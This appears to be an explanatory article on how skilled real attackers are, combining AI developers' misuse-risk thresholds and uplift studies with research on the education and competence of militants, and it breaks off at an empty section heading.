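# How Skilled Real Attackers Are, and What That Means for Estimates of AI Misuse Risk

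## What is attacker sophistication, and which attackers do AI risk assessments assume?

AI misuse is the use of artificial intelligence by people who intend harm, for example to plan an attack, break into computer systems or make a weapon. Since about 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, governments and academic researchers have tried to estimate how much misuse could add to the harm that violent people already cause. Much of this work concerns biological and chemical weapons, because a single successful attack could kill many people, and cyberattacks, because software lets one person reach many targets.

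Every estimate of AI misuse risk assumes something about the attacker's skill. An AI model might give a working virologist no new information, help a biology student a good deal, and give little or no help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The same model can therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on which attacker the analyst assumes. Terrorism researchers collect data on the education and competence of people who carried out or attempted attacks. AI researchers run experiments on volunteers to measure how much a model helps them. How useful those experiments are for estimating misuse risk depends largely on whether the volunteers resemble real attackers.

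### The parts of sophistication

A threat actor is a person or group who might try to cause deliberate harm, and sophistication is what that actor brings to an attempt. Sophistication has at least six parts, and an actor can be strong in one and weak in another, so a single scale from amateur to professional doesn't describe it well.

Knowledge is what a person could learn from books, papers and websites, and it is the part that a chatbot most obviously supplies. Hands-on skill is harder to pass on because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a task and which written instructions do not fully convey. A cook can read a bread recipe in a minute and still need to bake a dozen loaves to learn how the dough should feel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, hypothesises that learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge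 and troubleshooting", is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat.

Planning ability covers putting the steps in the right order, keeping the project secret and noticing problems early. Money buys equipment, materials and time away from a job. Persistence is the willingness to keep trying after repeated failures. Fluency with AI, the newest part of sophistication, is the ability to ask a model useful questions, give it the context it needs and catch its mistakes. A retired engineer with savings and patience may know no biology, while a doctoral student in microbiology may have the knowledge and bench skill but no money.

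AI strengthens some of the six more than others. A chatbot can supply knowledge directly, draft a plan, and advise on a failed experiment if the user describes the failure well, but it cannot supply money or materials. It may also make users more persistent, since a person who can keep asking for advice is probably slower to give up, though that is conjecture.

The word "novice" can cover people with very different skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported on the same policy and described the people of concern as having little to no scientific expertise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early evidence, describes a 2023 experiment whose participants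 were students with no scientific training. Someone with some relevant schooling knows the vocabulary, can follow a methods section and may have worked in a lab, while someone without it may not know what to ask. People without that schooling outnumber those with it many times over, and AI probably helps the two groups by very different amounts.

OpenAI tries to measure the full capability that a determined adversary could draw out of a model, so its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. The tests therefore assume an attacker who is a beginner in biology but an expert at using AI. Such people exist, but they are presumably a small share of those who meet OpenAI's definition of a novice. The test is deliberately cautious and gives an upper estimate of the help a typical beginner would get from the model.

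The term "expert" is just as imprecise. One test that OpenAI uses consists of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, written by virologists who hold or are studying for doctorates. To get credit for a question, a respondent must select every true statement in a list and no false ones. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1 percent, and only about one in five scored above 30.8 percent. Two people with the same degree can differ widely in how well they diagnose a failed experiment, as well as in money and patience.

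### A basic formula for risk

Since attackers differ so much, an analyst who wants a single number has to sort them into groups, work out the risk from each and add up the results. In symbols:

expected successful attacks per year = Σ (N × a × s), summed over the skill groups

For each group, N is the number of people in it. The attempt rate, a, is the share of them who try a given kind of attack in a year. The success rate, s, is the share of those attempts that succeed from start to finish. "Expected" means a long-run average, so an answer of 0.02 means an average of one success every fifty years.

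An invented example with two groups shows how the parts interact.

| Skill group | People | Attempt rate per year | Success rate | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Trained | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |

The untrained group makes ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The trained group makes one attempt every ten years, but its chance of success is 10%, a hundred times higher. Each group therefore adds 0.01 expected successful attacks per year, for a total of 0.02.

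Now suppose an AI model triples the success rate of the untrained people and does nothing for the trained ones. The untrained contribution rises to 0.03 successes a year and the total doubles to 0.04, or one success in twenty-five years. With correct arithmetic, an analyst who had assumed that only trained people attack would report no change, and one who had assumed that all attackers are untrained would report a tripling.

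AI can also change the attempt rate, since people may try something they would once have thought beyond them. The two effects multiply, so if the untrained group in the example also attempts twice as often, its contribution goes from 0.03 to 0.06 and the total reaches 0.07, 3.5 times its starting value. AI does not change the size of the groups, provided the analyst sorts people by the capabilities they had before using a model.

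The formula is simple, but the numbers that go into it are hard to get. For the most capable group in biology, Peppin and colleagues cite rough estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack would need. Many millions of people have an undergraduate science education. Attempted attacks are so rare that any estimate of their rate is unreliable.

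The formula needs the success rate of the people who actually attempt an attack, and they may differ from the rest of their group. If the science graduates who turn to violence are less organised or less patient than other science graduates, the average graduate's success rate will overstate the danger, and if they are more driven, it will understate it. The success rate also covers every step of an attack. Peppin and colleagues stress that gathering information is typically an early stage of a biological attack, and that an attacker who gets through it still has to find equipment, do the laboratory work and carry out the release. A tool that doubles a person's chance of passing the first stage doubles their chance of overall success only if the other stages stay as hard as they were, and an untrained person's overall chance would still be close to zero.

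The formula also counts successes without accounting for how much harm each one does. A success by a skilled group may kill far more people than one by an unskilled individual, so an analyst estimating deaths has to multiply each group's term by its expected deaths per success. This tends to give skilled groups more weight.

### What an uplift study measures

Researchers have tried harder to measure how AI changes the success rate than to measure any other term in the formula. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In an uplift study, a researcher randomly assigns volunteers to two groups. One group gets an AI model, the other (the control group) does not, and both attempt the same task under the same conditions. The task is a stand-in for the dangerous one, such as a written plan that specialists grade or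 a harmless laboratory procedure. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average, so the researcher can attribute the difference in their results to the model.

Measuring how much an AI model helps an attacker requires a control group that works without the model. In a 2023 experiment, three small groups of untrained students used chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack, and the experimenters concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues point out that the experiment had no group using only the internet, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, later ran a version with 45 participants and an internet-only group, and found no significant advantage from the models of the time. Peppin and colleagues use the term "marginal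 risk" for the risk an AI model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

What counts as an existing tool keeps changing. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A volunteer in a control group today may use a search engine with AI built in. The same model can therefore give equally skilled volunteers a large gain over the 2021 baseline and a small one over today's internet.

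A deeper limit is that random assignment makes the AI group resemble the control group but doesn't make either group resemble people outside the study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a mismatch between the recruited sample and the relevant population among the main threats to external validity, which is how well a result holds for the people one wants to know about. The paper draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which aimed at least in part to assess worst-case misuse. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most of the research teams had used convenience sampling, recruiting whoever was easiest to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

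A result from one group does not carry over to other people, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a study finds that AI doubles the share of biology undergraduates who complete a task, from 20 to 40 percent. A doubling is impossible among people who already succeed 60 percent of the time. Among people who almost never succeed, AI could multiply the success rate many times and still make little practical difference, or it might not help at all, because they cannot describe their problem well enough to get a useful answer. Researchers can even disagree about which of two populations AI helps more, depending on whether they report uplift as a ratio or in percentage points.

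People are getting better at using AI, which Paskov and colleagues treat as another threat to external validity. Results from volunteers who had barely used a chatbot in 2023 provide little evidence about attackers who have used one daily for years.

An uplift study also does not measure the attempt rate. Volunteers try the task because a researcher asks them to, so the study cannot show how many people would start a real attack because AI made it look possible. In terms of the formula, a good uplift study provides a change in s for one group and usually for one step, and the analyst has to get everything else from other sources.

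### The attackers in companies' safety thresholds

AI developers use this kind of evidence to decide when a model needs more protection. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Developers usually define these thresholds by whom a model could help and what it could help them do.

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it enables novices to create known threats by giving them meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches the upper one, Critical, when it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or when it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process "without human intervention". At High, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and it commits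 to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

Each threshold corresponds to a different change in the formula. Help to novices matters because there are so many of them, and OpenAI describes the resulting danger as a higher "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known weapons. Help to experts matters because each success could do so much harm, which OpenAI describes in terms of millions of deaths. In the second route to Critical, the model can do the whole job without human guidance, so the attacker's own knowledge and bench skill hardly matter, and the main remaining factors are money and intent.

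Someone with real training who makes a known weapon with AI's help falls between the two thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had a "medium" level for roughly this case. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in the April 2025 version, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. Dropping the medium level is defensible if a model that helps trained people will soon help novices as well, but it is harder to justify if most of the risk comes from trained people, because their success rate could rise for some time before a model helps beginners much.

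The two thresholds were still in use when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI rated the model High, but not Critical, for biology and chemistry. The High threshold concerns novices, but no novices took part in the four tests OpenAI ran to check it. All four tests consist of questions about laboratory problems, and OpenAI based the passing marks on how specialists performed, most of whom had doctorates. On the virology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent against a mark of 31 percent. On questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41.4 percent, below the mark of 54 percent. It passed three of the four tests once OpenAI had counted refusals as correct answers, a deliberately cautious way of scoring.

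The reasoning behind such tests is that a beginner who can consult a specialist is more capable than an ordinary beginner. That is plausible, but it does not settle whether the beginner would recognise when to ask for help, describe the problem accurately and carry out the advice by hand. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory uplift studies might change it. So for now, the company's judgement about novices rests largely on how the model compares with experts.

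OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks barely specify an attacker. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or run a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal". At that level, an attacker would need only to state a goal. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, so an attacker's technical skill matters much less for this model than for its predecessors, and it matters more who wants to attack and who can get past the safeguards.

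These definitions may change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to reflect the abilities of future models, but it gave no new thresholds. The company also has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and it warns that the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently.

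Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025, version 2.2) to withholding dangerous models until it has adequate protections. It has changed the policy's description of attackers several times. In the second version, Anthropic set its main weapons threshold at significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" in obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's definition is worded similarly but requires a background relevant to the weapon. A graduate in computer science or mathematics meets Anthropic's example but might fail OpenAI's test, and far more people have degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) than have training in biology or chemistry. Anthropic also includes groups, whose members can pool what they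 know.

In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop such weapons. Unlike OpenAI's lone expert, a state programme has staff, money, laboratories and legal cover, so the help that matters to it is new design ideas or speed. A model could therefore cross one company's upper threshold without crossing the other's. In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its promise to guard the model itself against theft, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. An organisation that could steal a model and remove its protections would get more from it than any ordinary user, so this exclusion also matters for estimates of misuse risk.

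Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The new policy has a separate threshold for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons, which the company revised in version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.3 was the third update since the rewrite, though most of the changes had nothing to do with attackers. Comparing a risk finding from 2025 with one from late 2026 therefore requires checking which version each used.

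Google DeepMind describes the attackers it assumes by their resources. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, referred to a non-expert individual. The company changed this to a low-resourced actor in February 2025, and to actors with low to medium resources in September 2025. The change matters because training and money are separate parts of sophistication. A postdoctoral researcher with a small salary is highly trained but low-resourced, and a wealthy extremist with no science degree is the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic would class the researcher as an expert and the extremist as a novice at most, while the extremist would rank higher under Google DeepMind's wording.

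### The attackers in government documents

Governments have tended to describe the attacker briefly or not at all. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, counted a model as potentially dangerous if it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon. That wording specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so the same advice would count equally whether a model gave it to a chemist or a teenager, though only the chemist could use it.

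According to Peppin and colleagues, an official American commission on biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided nothing beyond what was already on the internet. This argument fits an attacker who can find the relevant papers, understand them and tell which are sound, but a clear explanation of public material helps someone who cannot. Models have also improved greatly since then, so the finding is weak evidence about the risk from those of late 2026.

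The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international panel of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, focuses on novices in its account of biological and chemical risk. It notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Ruling out such help is a demanding standard, and failing to meet it does not show that novices had received help or that they were the people likely to try to develop these weapons.

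## How educated are people who commit political violence?

Education is the best-documented part of an attacker's sophistication. Obituaries, court files and membership forms often record a person's degree but almost never their patience or manual skill. Schooling is only a rough guide to skill, but AI developers also use it to describe the attackers they worry about.

Economists and sociologists have studied the education of militants for more than twenty years. Members of organised armed groups in the Middle East have usually had more education than the people around them, which surprised many who saw terrorism as a product of poverty. Jihadists living in Western countries seem to have had less, and there is little evidence on attackers who don't belong to any organisation.

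### Hezbollah and the Palestinian groups

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, printed biographies of its dead fighters in a weekly newspaper. Eli Hurvitz of Tel Aviv University used these biographies to collect details of 129 members of its military wing who died in action between 1982 and 1994. A 1996 Lebanese government survey provides a comparison group of 120,796 people aged 15 to 38, the same age range as the fighters.

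The biographies give the schooling of 78 fighters, 47 percent of whom had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38 percent of the comparison group. At university level, the shares were similar, at 14 percent of the fighters and 15 percent of the comparison group. Most of the fighters were 25 or younger when they died, so a comparison with people their own age would probably show a wider gap. But 42 percent came from Beirut, where schooling is better than elsewhere in the country, and the link between education and membership is no longer statistically significant after controlling for region. Only three of the 129 fighters died in suicide attacks, and the fighters most often died attacking military posts, so many of them were closer to guerrillas than to terrorists in the usual sense.

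The figures for Palestinian militants are much more striking. The economist Claude Berrebi collected biographies that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had published of their own members. According to *Does Poverty Motivate Terror* (2016), an article about his work by the news agency JNS, he analysed 285 militants active between the late 1980s and May 2002. Sixteen percent were poor, compared with 31 percent of Palestinians in general. Of the 208 whose education records he found, 65 percent had some higher education, compared with 15 percent of Palestinians of the same age, sex and religion. The published article, *Evidence about the Link Between Education, Poverty and Terrorism among Palestinians*, reports that education and a higher standard of living were both associated with joining the two groups and with becoming a suicide bomber, while marriage made participation less likely.

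An obvious weakness of these biographies is that the organisations wrote them, and a group that wants to honour its dead has more reason to mention a university place than a failed exam. Even so, the exaggeration would have to be enormous to turn 15 percent into 65.

Berrebi's explanation is that militants see their violence as politics rather than crime, and that educated people take more part in politics of every kind. In a December 2001 poll of Palestinians, support for armed attacks on Israeli targets rose from 72 percent among illiterate respondents to 86 percent among those with secondary schooling. This fits Berrebi's explanation, although supporting attacks is very different from carrying one out.

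### Jihadists and the engineers

The al-Qaeda specialist Marc Sageman found a similar pattern among international jihadists. PBS reports that 63 percent of his sample had gone to college, compared with five or six percent in what it called the third world. Three-quarters were professionals or semi-professionals, and the average age at joining was 26. The comparison is rough because the men came from particular countries and mostly comfortable families, while the five or six percent is an average for poor countries as a whole.

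*Engineers of jihad*, by the sociologists Gambetta and Hertog (2016), is the most detailed work on what militants studied. It found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had a background in engineering. ASIS's *Engineering Jihad*, a report on a talk by Hertog, describes their original sample of 404 militants of 30 nationalities, from groups including Hamas, Jemaah Islamiyah in South-East Asia and the international jihadist movement. Gambetta and Hertog found education records for 284 of the militants, of whom 196 had attended university, though some had not finished. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 78 (44 percent) had studied engineering. Islamic studies came next with 34.

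How over-represented engineers are depends on the comparison and the measure. Engineers were 19 percent of the full sample of 404, against about 3.5 percent of working men in the countries concerned. Part of that gap arises because militants were more likely than other men to have attended university. To isolate the choice of subject, militants who had attended university can be compared with male students in the same countries. Among these militants 44 percent were engineers, against 18 percent of the students, or about two and a half times the share. The odds (engineers for every non-engineer) were about three and a half times as high. Summaries of the research that say three or four times are usually quoting the odds.

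Another widely repeated figure also depends on how people without records are counted. Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of Hertog's talk, reports that members of these groups are four times as likely as the general population to have higher education. University enrolment in the Arab world was about 12 percent in the 1980s, and 69 percent of militants with known records had attended university, which would give a ratio nearer six. Counting everyone without a record as having no higher education lowers the militants' share to 49 percent and the ratio to four.

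Gambetta and Hertog reject the idea that recruiters sought engineers for their technical ability, which would make the engineers a sign of deliberate investment in skill. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, they said that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work such as bomb-making or communications. Only 15 percent of those whose role they could identify were bomb-makers. They doubt that a university course makes an engineer better at such work than a former soldier or a car mechanic, and they note that many extremist groups have managed without engineers. In Hamas, engineers often held senior management posts with no technical function.

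Gambetta and Hertog's explanation combines frustrated ambition with temperament. Engineering is among the most selective degrees in much of the Muslim world, so its graduates were the most frustrated when economies stalled and good jobs failed to appear. Evidence from Saudi Arabia, where engineers could easily find work, fits this explanation, since only two of 20 Saudi militants whose field of study is known were engineers. They also argue that engineers are more likely than other graduates to want order and unambiguous answers, which would explain why engineers turn up in far-right groups as well as Islamist ones but are almost absent from the far left.

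Some recruiters did look for technical people. A British intelligence dossier leaked to the press in 2005 described extremists on campuses who targeted students with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. Such recruiting can't easily explain a pattern that appears in so many unconnected groups, but it does mean that "not recruited for skill" describes a general tendency with exceptions.

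For AI misuse, the subject people studied matters as much as their level of education. Of the 178, 78 were engineers and only 23 others had studied medicine, pharmacology or the sciences. Most of the 178 would therefore fit Anthropic's 2025 example of a STEM degree, but far fewer would meet OpenAI's stricter wording for biology. Few used their degrees to work on weapons of any kind. The people who sought chemical or biological weapons are a separate and much smaller group.

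### The Algerians, and the recruits after 2003

Sageman, who spoke on the same panel as Hertog, praised the research but thought the sample was biased towards groups that matter to the West. It left out Algerian and Moroccan groups in which engineers were not over-represented, and he called the Algerian movement by far the largest jihadi movement, with more than 100,000 killings over ten years. He also argued that people arrested after 2003 differed so much from those arrested earlier that a combined figure describes neither generation.

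Hertog agreed that later militants differed from earlier ones, but said they differed in their level of education rather than the type. Fewer had degrees, and those who did were still mostly engineers. He thus defended the finding about engineering but conceded the one about education, which matters more for estimating attackers' skill. The sample did include a North African cluster with many engineers, but the Algerian movement was large enough that it could still shift the overall average a good deal if its rank and file had little schooling.

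Gambetta and Hertog's data on the West show the change Hertog described. They listed 265 Islamist extremists who were citizens or residents of Western countries and had carried out or plotted attacks in the West, nearly all after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They could establish the education of only 54. Of those, 33 had been to university, and of the 22 whose subject they could find, 13 were engineers. The records gave an occupation but no education for another 38 people, none of whom had a professional job. About a fifth of the 265 had a criminal background. Hertog described the group as relatively marginal socially, and Robert Leiken of the Nixon Center, another speaker, thought the number of educated violent Islamists in Europe might be "a couple of dozen people".

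### The Islamic State's entry forms

Obituaries and press reports favour people who became notable. A defector from the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, supplied records closer to personnel files. NBC News passed them to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy. The center's report, *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016), narrowed about 11,000 files to 4,188 individual recruits who had entered Syria, mainly in 2013 and 2014. About 98 percent of the files matched ones the US Defense Department already held.

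The largest group, 1,371 recruits, reported a high school education. Another 1,028 had some college-level education, and 714 had stopped at elementary or middle school. Only 36, about 1 percent of those who answered, reported postgraduate study or an advanced degree. Their subjects included Islamic history, accounting, chemical engineering, pharmacy and computer science. Western recruits were only slightly more likely than non-Western recruits to have gone beyond high school (35 percent versus 33 percent), but much less likely to have only elementary or middle schooling (11 percent versus 24 percent).

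A World Bank study compared 3,803 foreign recruits from the same period with people aged 20 to 35 in their home regions, a comparison missing from the forms (Defense One, 2016). Recruits from the Middle East, North Africa, and South and East Asia were significantly better educated than their countrymen, while those from Europe and Central Asia were about as educated as theirs. A year or two of college was therefore ordinary for a European recruit's generation but not for a Moroccan recruit's.

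The recruits' jobs were less skilled than their schooling would suggest. Of those who gave an occupation, 20 percent were unskilled labourers, 18 percent worked in low-skilled trades and 17 percent were students. Only about 70 worked in computing. The term "college-educated" covers both a practising engineer and a man who studied for two years and then laid tiles, though their skills differ.

Islamic State officials did look for skilled recruits. One form belonged to a 28-year-old with a master's degree in chemical engineering who had lived in Germany for seven years, and an official marked it as important because of his experience in chemistry. In a 2008 internal review, the group's predecessor in Iraq criticized its commanders for giving recruits jobs that did not match their abilities. The review cited a fit, multilingual volunteer from Italy with a background in information technology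 who sat idle for months and died while trying to leave. Because a group can have educated members without using their skills, education levels alone do not show how competently violent extremists perform in practice.

### Extremists in the United States and people without a group

The largest US source is *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)*, a dataset that START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, built from public sources. It covers more than 3,500 extremists, violent and non-violent, from 1948 to 2022. START found that most of them came from middle-class backgrounds and had at least some college education. It also found that people on the far left and jihadists tended to radicalise in early adulthood, while people on the far right often did so later in life.

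College attendance was much rarer in America in 1948 than it is today, so the same finding could mean that extremists from the 1960s were unusually educated and that recent ones are typical. The dataset also mixes people who committed violence with people who did not, and the two groups can differ in schooling. Among activists for Bengali independence under British rule, those who turned to terrorism were better educated than the general population but less educated than the activists who stayed peaceful.

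Far-right extremists have generally had less schooling than Islamists or the far left. Among 287 right-wing extremists and neo-Nazis from 33 German and Austrian groups, Gambetta and Hertog could identify only 29 with higher education, about one in ten. Left-wing urban guerrillas have been much better educated. According to press reports, about two-thirds of more than 350 members of 18 urban guerrilla and terrorist groups active between 1966 and 1976 had some university training, though these reports overrepresent leaders and core members.

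CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (2025), from an American research organisation, is newer and narrower. It contains life histories of 319 domestic violent extremists and focuses on their psychological and social circumstances and trauma, partly to avoid repeating what PIRUS already records. This information may be more useful than a list of degrees for judging persistence and planning.

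Minors complicate all of these counts. About 400 of the Islamic State's recruits were under 18, including 41 who were 15 or younger. Almost nobody that age has a degree, so a dataset with many teenagers will show low education even if its members are clever and would have gone to university. If teenagers make up a larger share of attackers in the 2020s than they did in Berrebi's or Sageman's samples, older figures overstate the schooling of today's attackers, but that difference would not be evidence about their ability to learn.

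### Missing records

Much of the disagreement between these datasets comes from missing education records. The table shows the share of each sample with some higher education, first among people whose education is known, then among the whole sample, assuming that people without a record had none.

| Sample | People | Education known | Higher education, if known | Higher education, blanks counted as none |
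|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah dead, 1982–94 | 129 | 78 | 14% | 9% |
| Palestinian militants, to 2002 | 285 | 208 | 65% | 47% |
| Members of violent Islamist groups, mostly in Muslim countries | 404 | 284 | 69% | 49% |
| Islamists plotting in the West | 265 | 54 | 61% | 12% |
| Islamic State recruits, 2013–14 | 4,188 | about 3,400 | 31% | 25% |

For the plotters in the West, the choice of figure changes the conclusion. Taken at face value, 61 percent makes them about as educated as Hamas, while 12 percent makes them less educated than most of their neighbours. Gambetta and Hertog prefer the low figure. Reporters who mention one plotter's degree would presumably mention his accomplice's too, so a plotter whose education goes unreported probably had no degree. In the larger sample from Muslim countries, the people with missing data are more likely to be minor figures nobody wrote about,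 who probably also had less schooling than the leaders. In both samples, the true share is probably closer to the right-hand column than to the headline figure.

The table also shows how much the type of source matters. The two highest shares among known cases outside the West come from samples that favour people whom others chose to commemorate or write about. The share from the entry forms, which covered ordinary arrivals, is about half as large.

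### What organisations choose

Those differences fit a model that the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita set out in *The Quality of Terror* (2005). The model includes a government, a terrorist organisation and potential volunteers. People with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, because they have the least to lose by giving up ordinary work. The organisation screens volunteers and takes the abler ones, so researchers who look at actual operatives see only the people who passed.

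Suppose that 20 percent of a population have degrees but only 10 percent of a terrorist organisation's 1,000 volunteers do. The organisation needs 100 people and picks 60 of the 100 graduates and 40 of the 900 others. A researcher who studies its members would find that 60 percent are graduates and might conclude that education draws people to terrorism, even though graduates were less likely than others to volunteer.

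The model also explains why terrorism can rise when economies do badly even though operatives are not especially poor. In a recession capable people have less to lose, so better candidates come forward. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor examine this prediction in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, using data on Palestinian suicide attackers. They argue that a weak economy may let organisations send better-qualified people on more complex missions, even if it does not lead to more attacks.

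The Islamic State's records allow a more direct test, because recruits stated whether they wanted to be ordinary fighters or suicide attackers. *WHO Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber* (Morris, 2020) found that recruits who volunteered for suicide attacks had less education and less religious knowledge than other recruits. That matches the model's account of volunteers and suggests that leaders chose the educated suicide attackers seen elsewhere. The World Bank study used similar records but found the opposite, that the share of recruits who asked to be suicide fighters rose with education. The two studies may differ in which recruits they include or what they adjust for, and the test is inconclusive until someone reconciles them.

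A broader problem for the model is that people arriving at the Syrian border had gone through less selection than members of a secret cell, yet those from the Middle East were still better educated than their countrymen. The journey took money and confidence, which may have favored educated people. Or educated people in that region may have been more willing to volunteer, as the Palestinian poll would suggest.

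Lone actors come straight from the pool of people willing to act, with no recruiter to turn away the least able. If Bueno de Mesquita is right about that pool, lone attackers should be less educated than members of Hamas or al-Qaeda, and risk estimates based on studies of organised groups will overstate their skill. The post-2003 plotters in the West, many of whom were in small local cells, also suggest this. But his model describes people who offer themselves to an organisation, so it leaves out capable loners who distrust groups. Attacks that require scientific knowledge may also deter people who doubt they could carry them out. An AI model that makes the task look easier could weaken that deterrent and lead more low-skilled people to try.

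### From the share of attackers to the rate among graduates

"Sixty-five percent of militants had higher education" and "people with higher education are more likely to become militants" are different statements, and the first can be true when the second is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects them:

P(militant | educated) = P(educated | militant) × P(militant) ÷ P(educated)

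The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the chance that an educated person is a militant.

Berrebi's percentages can be put into the formula with an invented figure for how common militants are, 2 in 10,000. In a population of one million, 200 people would be militants and 150,000 (15 percent) would have some higher education. If 65 percent of the militants had higher education, that would be 130 militants with higher education and 70 without.

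- Among the educated, the rate is 130 out of 150,000, or about 8.7 in 10,000.
- Among everyone else, it is 70 out of 850,000, or about 0.8 in 10,000.

In this population, educated people are about ten times as likely as others to be militants, but fewer than 0.1 percent of educated people are. If 65 percent of the whole million had higher education, the same share as among the militants, the rate would be 2 in 10,000 for people with and without it, and education would not help predict who joins. If 80 percent of the population had higher education, educated people would be less likely than others to join. START's finding that most American extremists have been to college therefore can't be interpreted without figures for other Americans of the same age and period.

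Cerina, Barrie and colleagues, in *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism*, carried out this reversal with real data. They compared 1,051 Islamic State recruits from nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa with 5,093 Muslim men from a population survey conducted before most of the recruits joined. This case-control design comes from the study of rare diseases, where researchers collect nearly every case but only a small sample of healthy people, then correct for the imbalance with an outside estimate of how common the disease is. Here, the estimated recruitment rate ranged from about 4 per 100,000 in Egypt to about 200 per 100,000 in Tunisia. The method also allows for a few survey respondents having later become recruits.

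Education mattered less than the raw shares suggest. For an unmarried 26-year-old who was not a student, unemployed, or in manual or farm work, the model's estimate was about 2.8 recruits per 10,000 with a university education and 2.3 without, a difference of roughly a fifth. Unemployment and low-status work had a much larger effect, lowering the chance of joining. The effect of university was larger in the separate analyses of Egypt and Tunisia. In Egypt, men with a degree and a poor job were more likely to join, as the frustrated-ambition theory predicts, but in Tunisia they were not. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the Egyptian analysis rests on only 66 recruits.

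The attempt rate in the risk formula is the chance that a person in a given group attacks, whereas datasets on extremists give the group's share of attackers. An analyst who knows the total number of attempts can use the shares directly. If educated people make 65 percent of 200 attempts, they make 130, whatever the size of the educated population. The analyst needs the rate when the population changes. If the number of educated people in the example doubled and the rates for both groups held steady, there would be about 318 militants instead of 200, and 82 percent of them would be educated. But the rates probably wouldn't hold steady, because the additional students would be people who would have stayed out of university in an earlier generation, and they might be no more inclined to militancy than before.

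## How competent are violent extremists in practice?

Educated attackers often fail. In June 2007 a doctor and a doctoral student tried to drive a burning car into a terminal at Glasgow Airport, but they hit a security barrier and destroyed only the car. The day before, they had left two car bombs near a London nightclub. Paramedics spotted one, and a tow truck removed the other because it was parked illegally. In *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise*, Byman (2010) uses the case to argue that many plotters in the West are well educated but fail because they lack operational know-how. The article, written with Christine Fair, first appeared in The Atlantic as "The Case for Calling Them Nitwits".

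Their other examples follow the same pattern. A Nigerian engineering graduate tried to blow up a flight to Detroit in 2009 but could not detonate his explosives. A few months later, another graduate's car bomb failed to explode in Times Square, although he had reportedly trained in Pakistan. In Afghanistan, about half of the Taliban's suicide bombers killed only themselves, a rate that had not improved over five years and hundreds of attempts. Byman and Fair chose cases to counter the image of the cunning terrorist, so their article is better evidence that incompetence exists than of how common it is. They name one clear exception, Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He had spent months training in Afghanistan and had help from al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

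### Bungled plots and bungled successes

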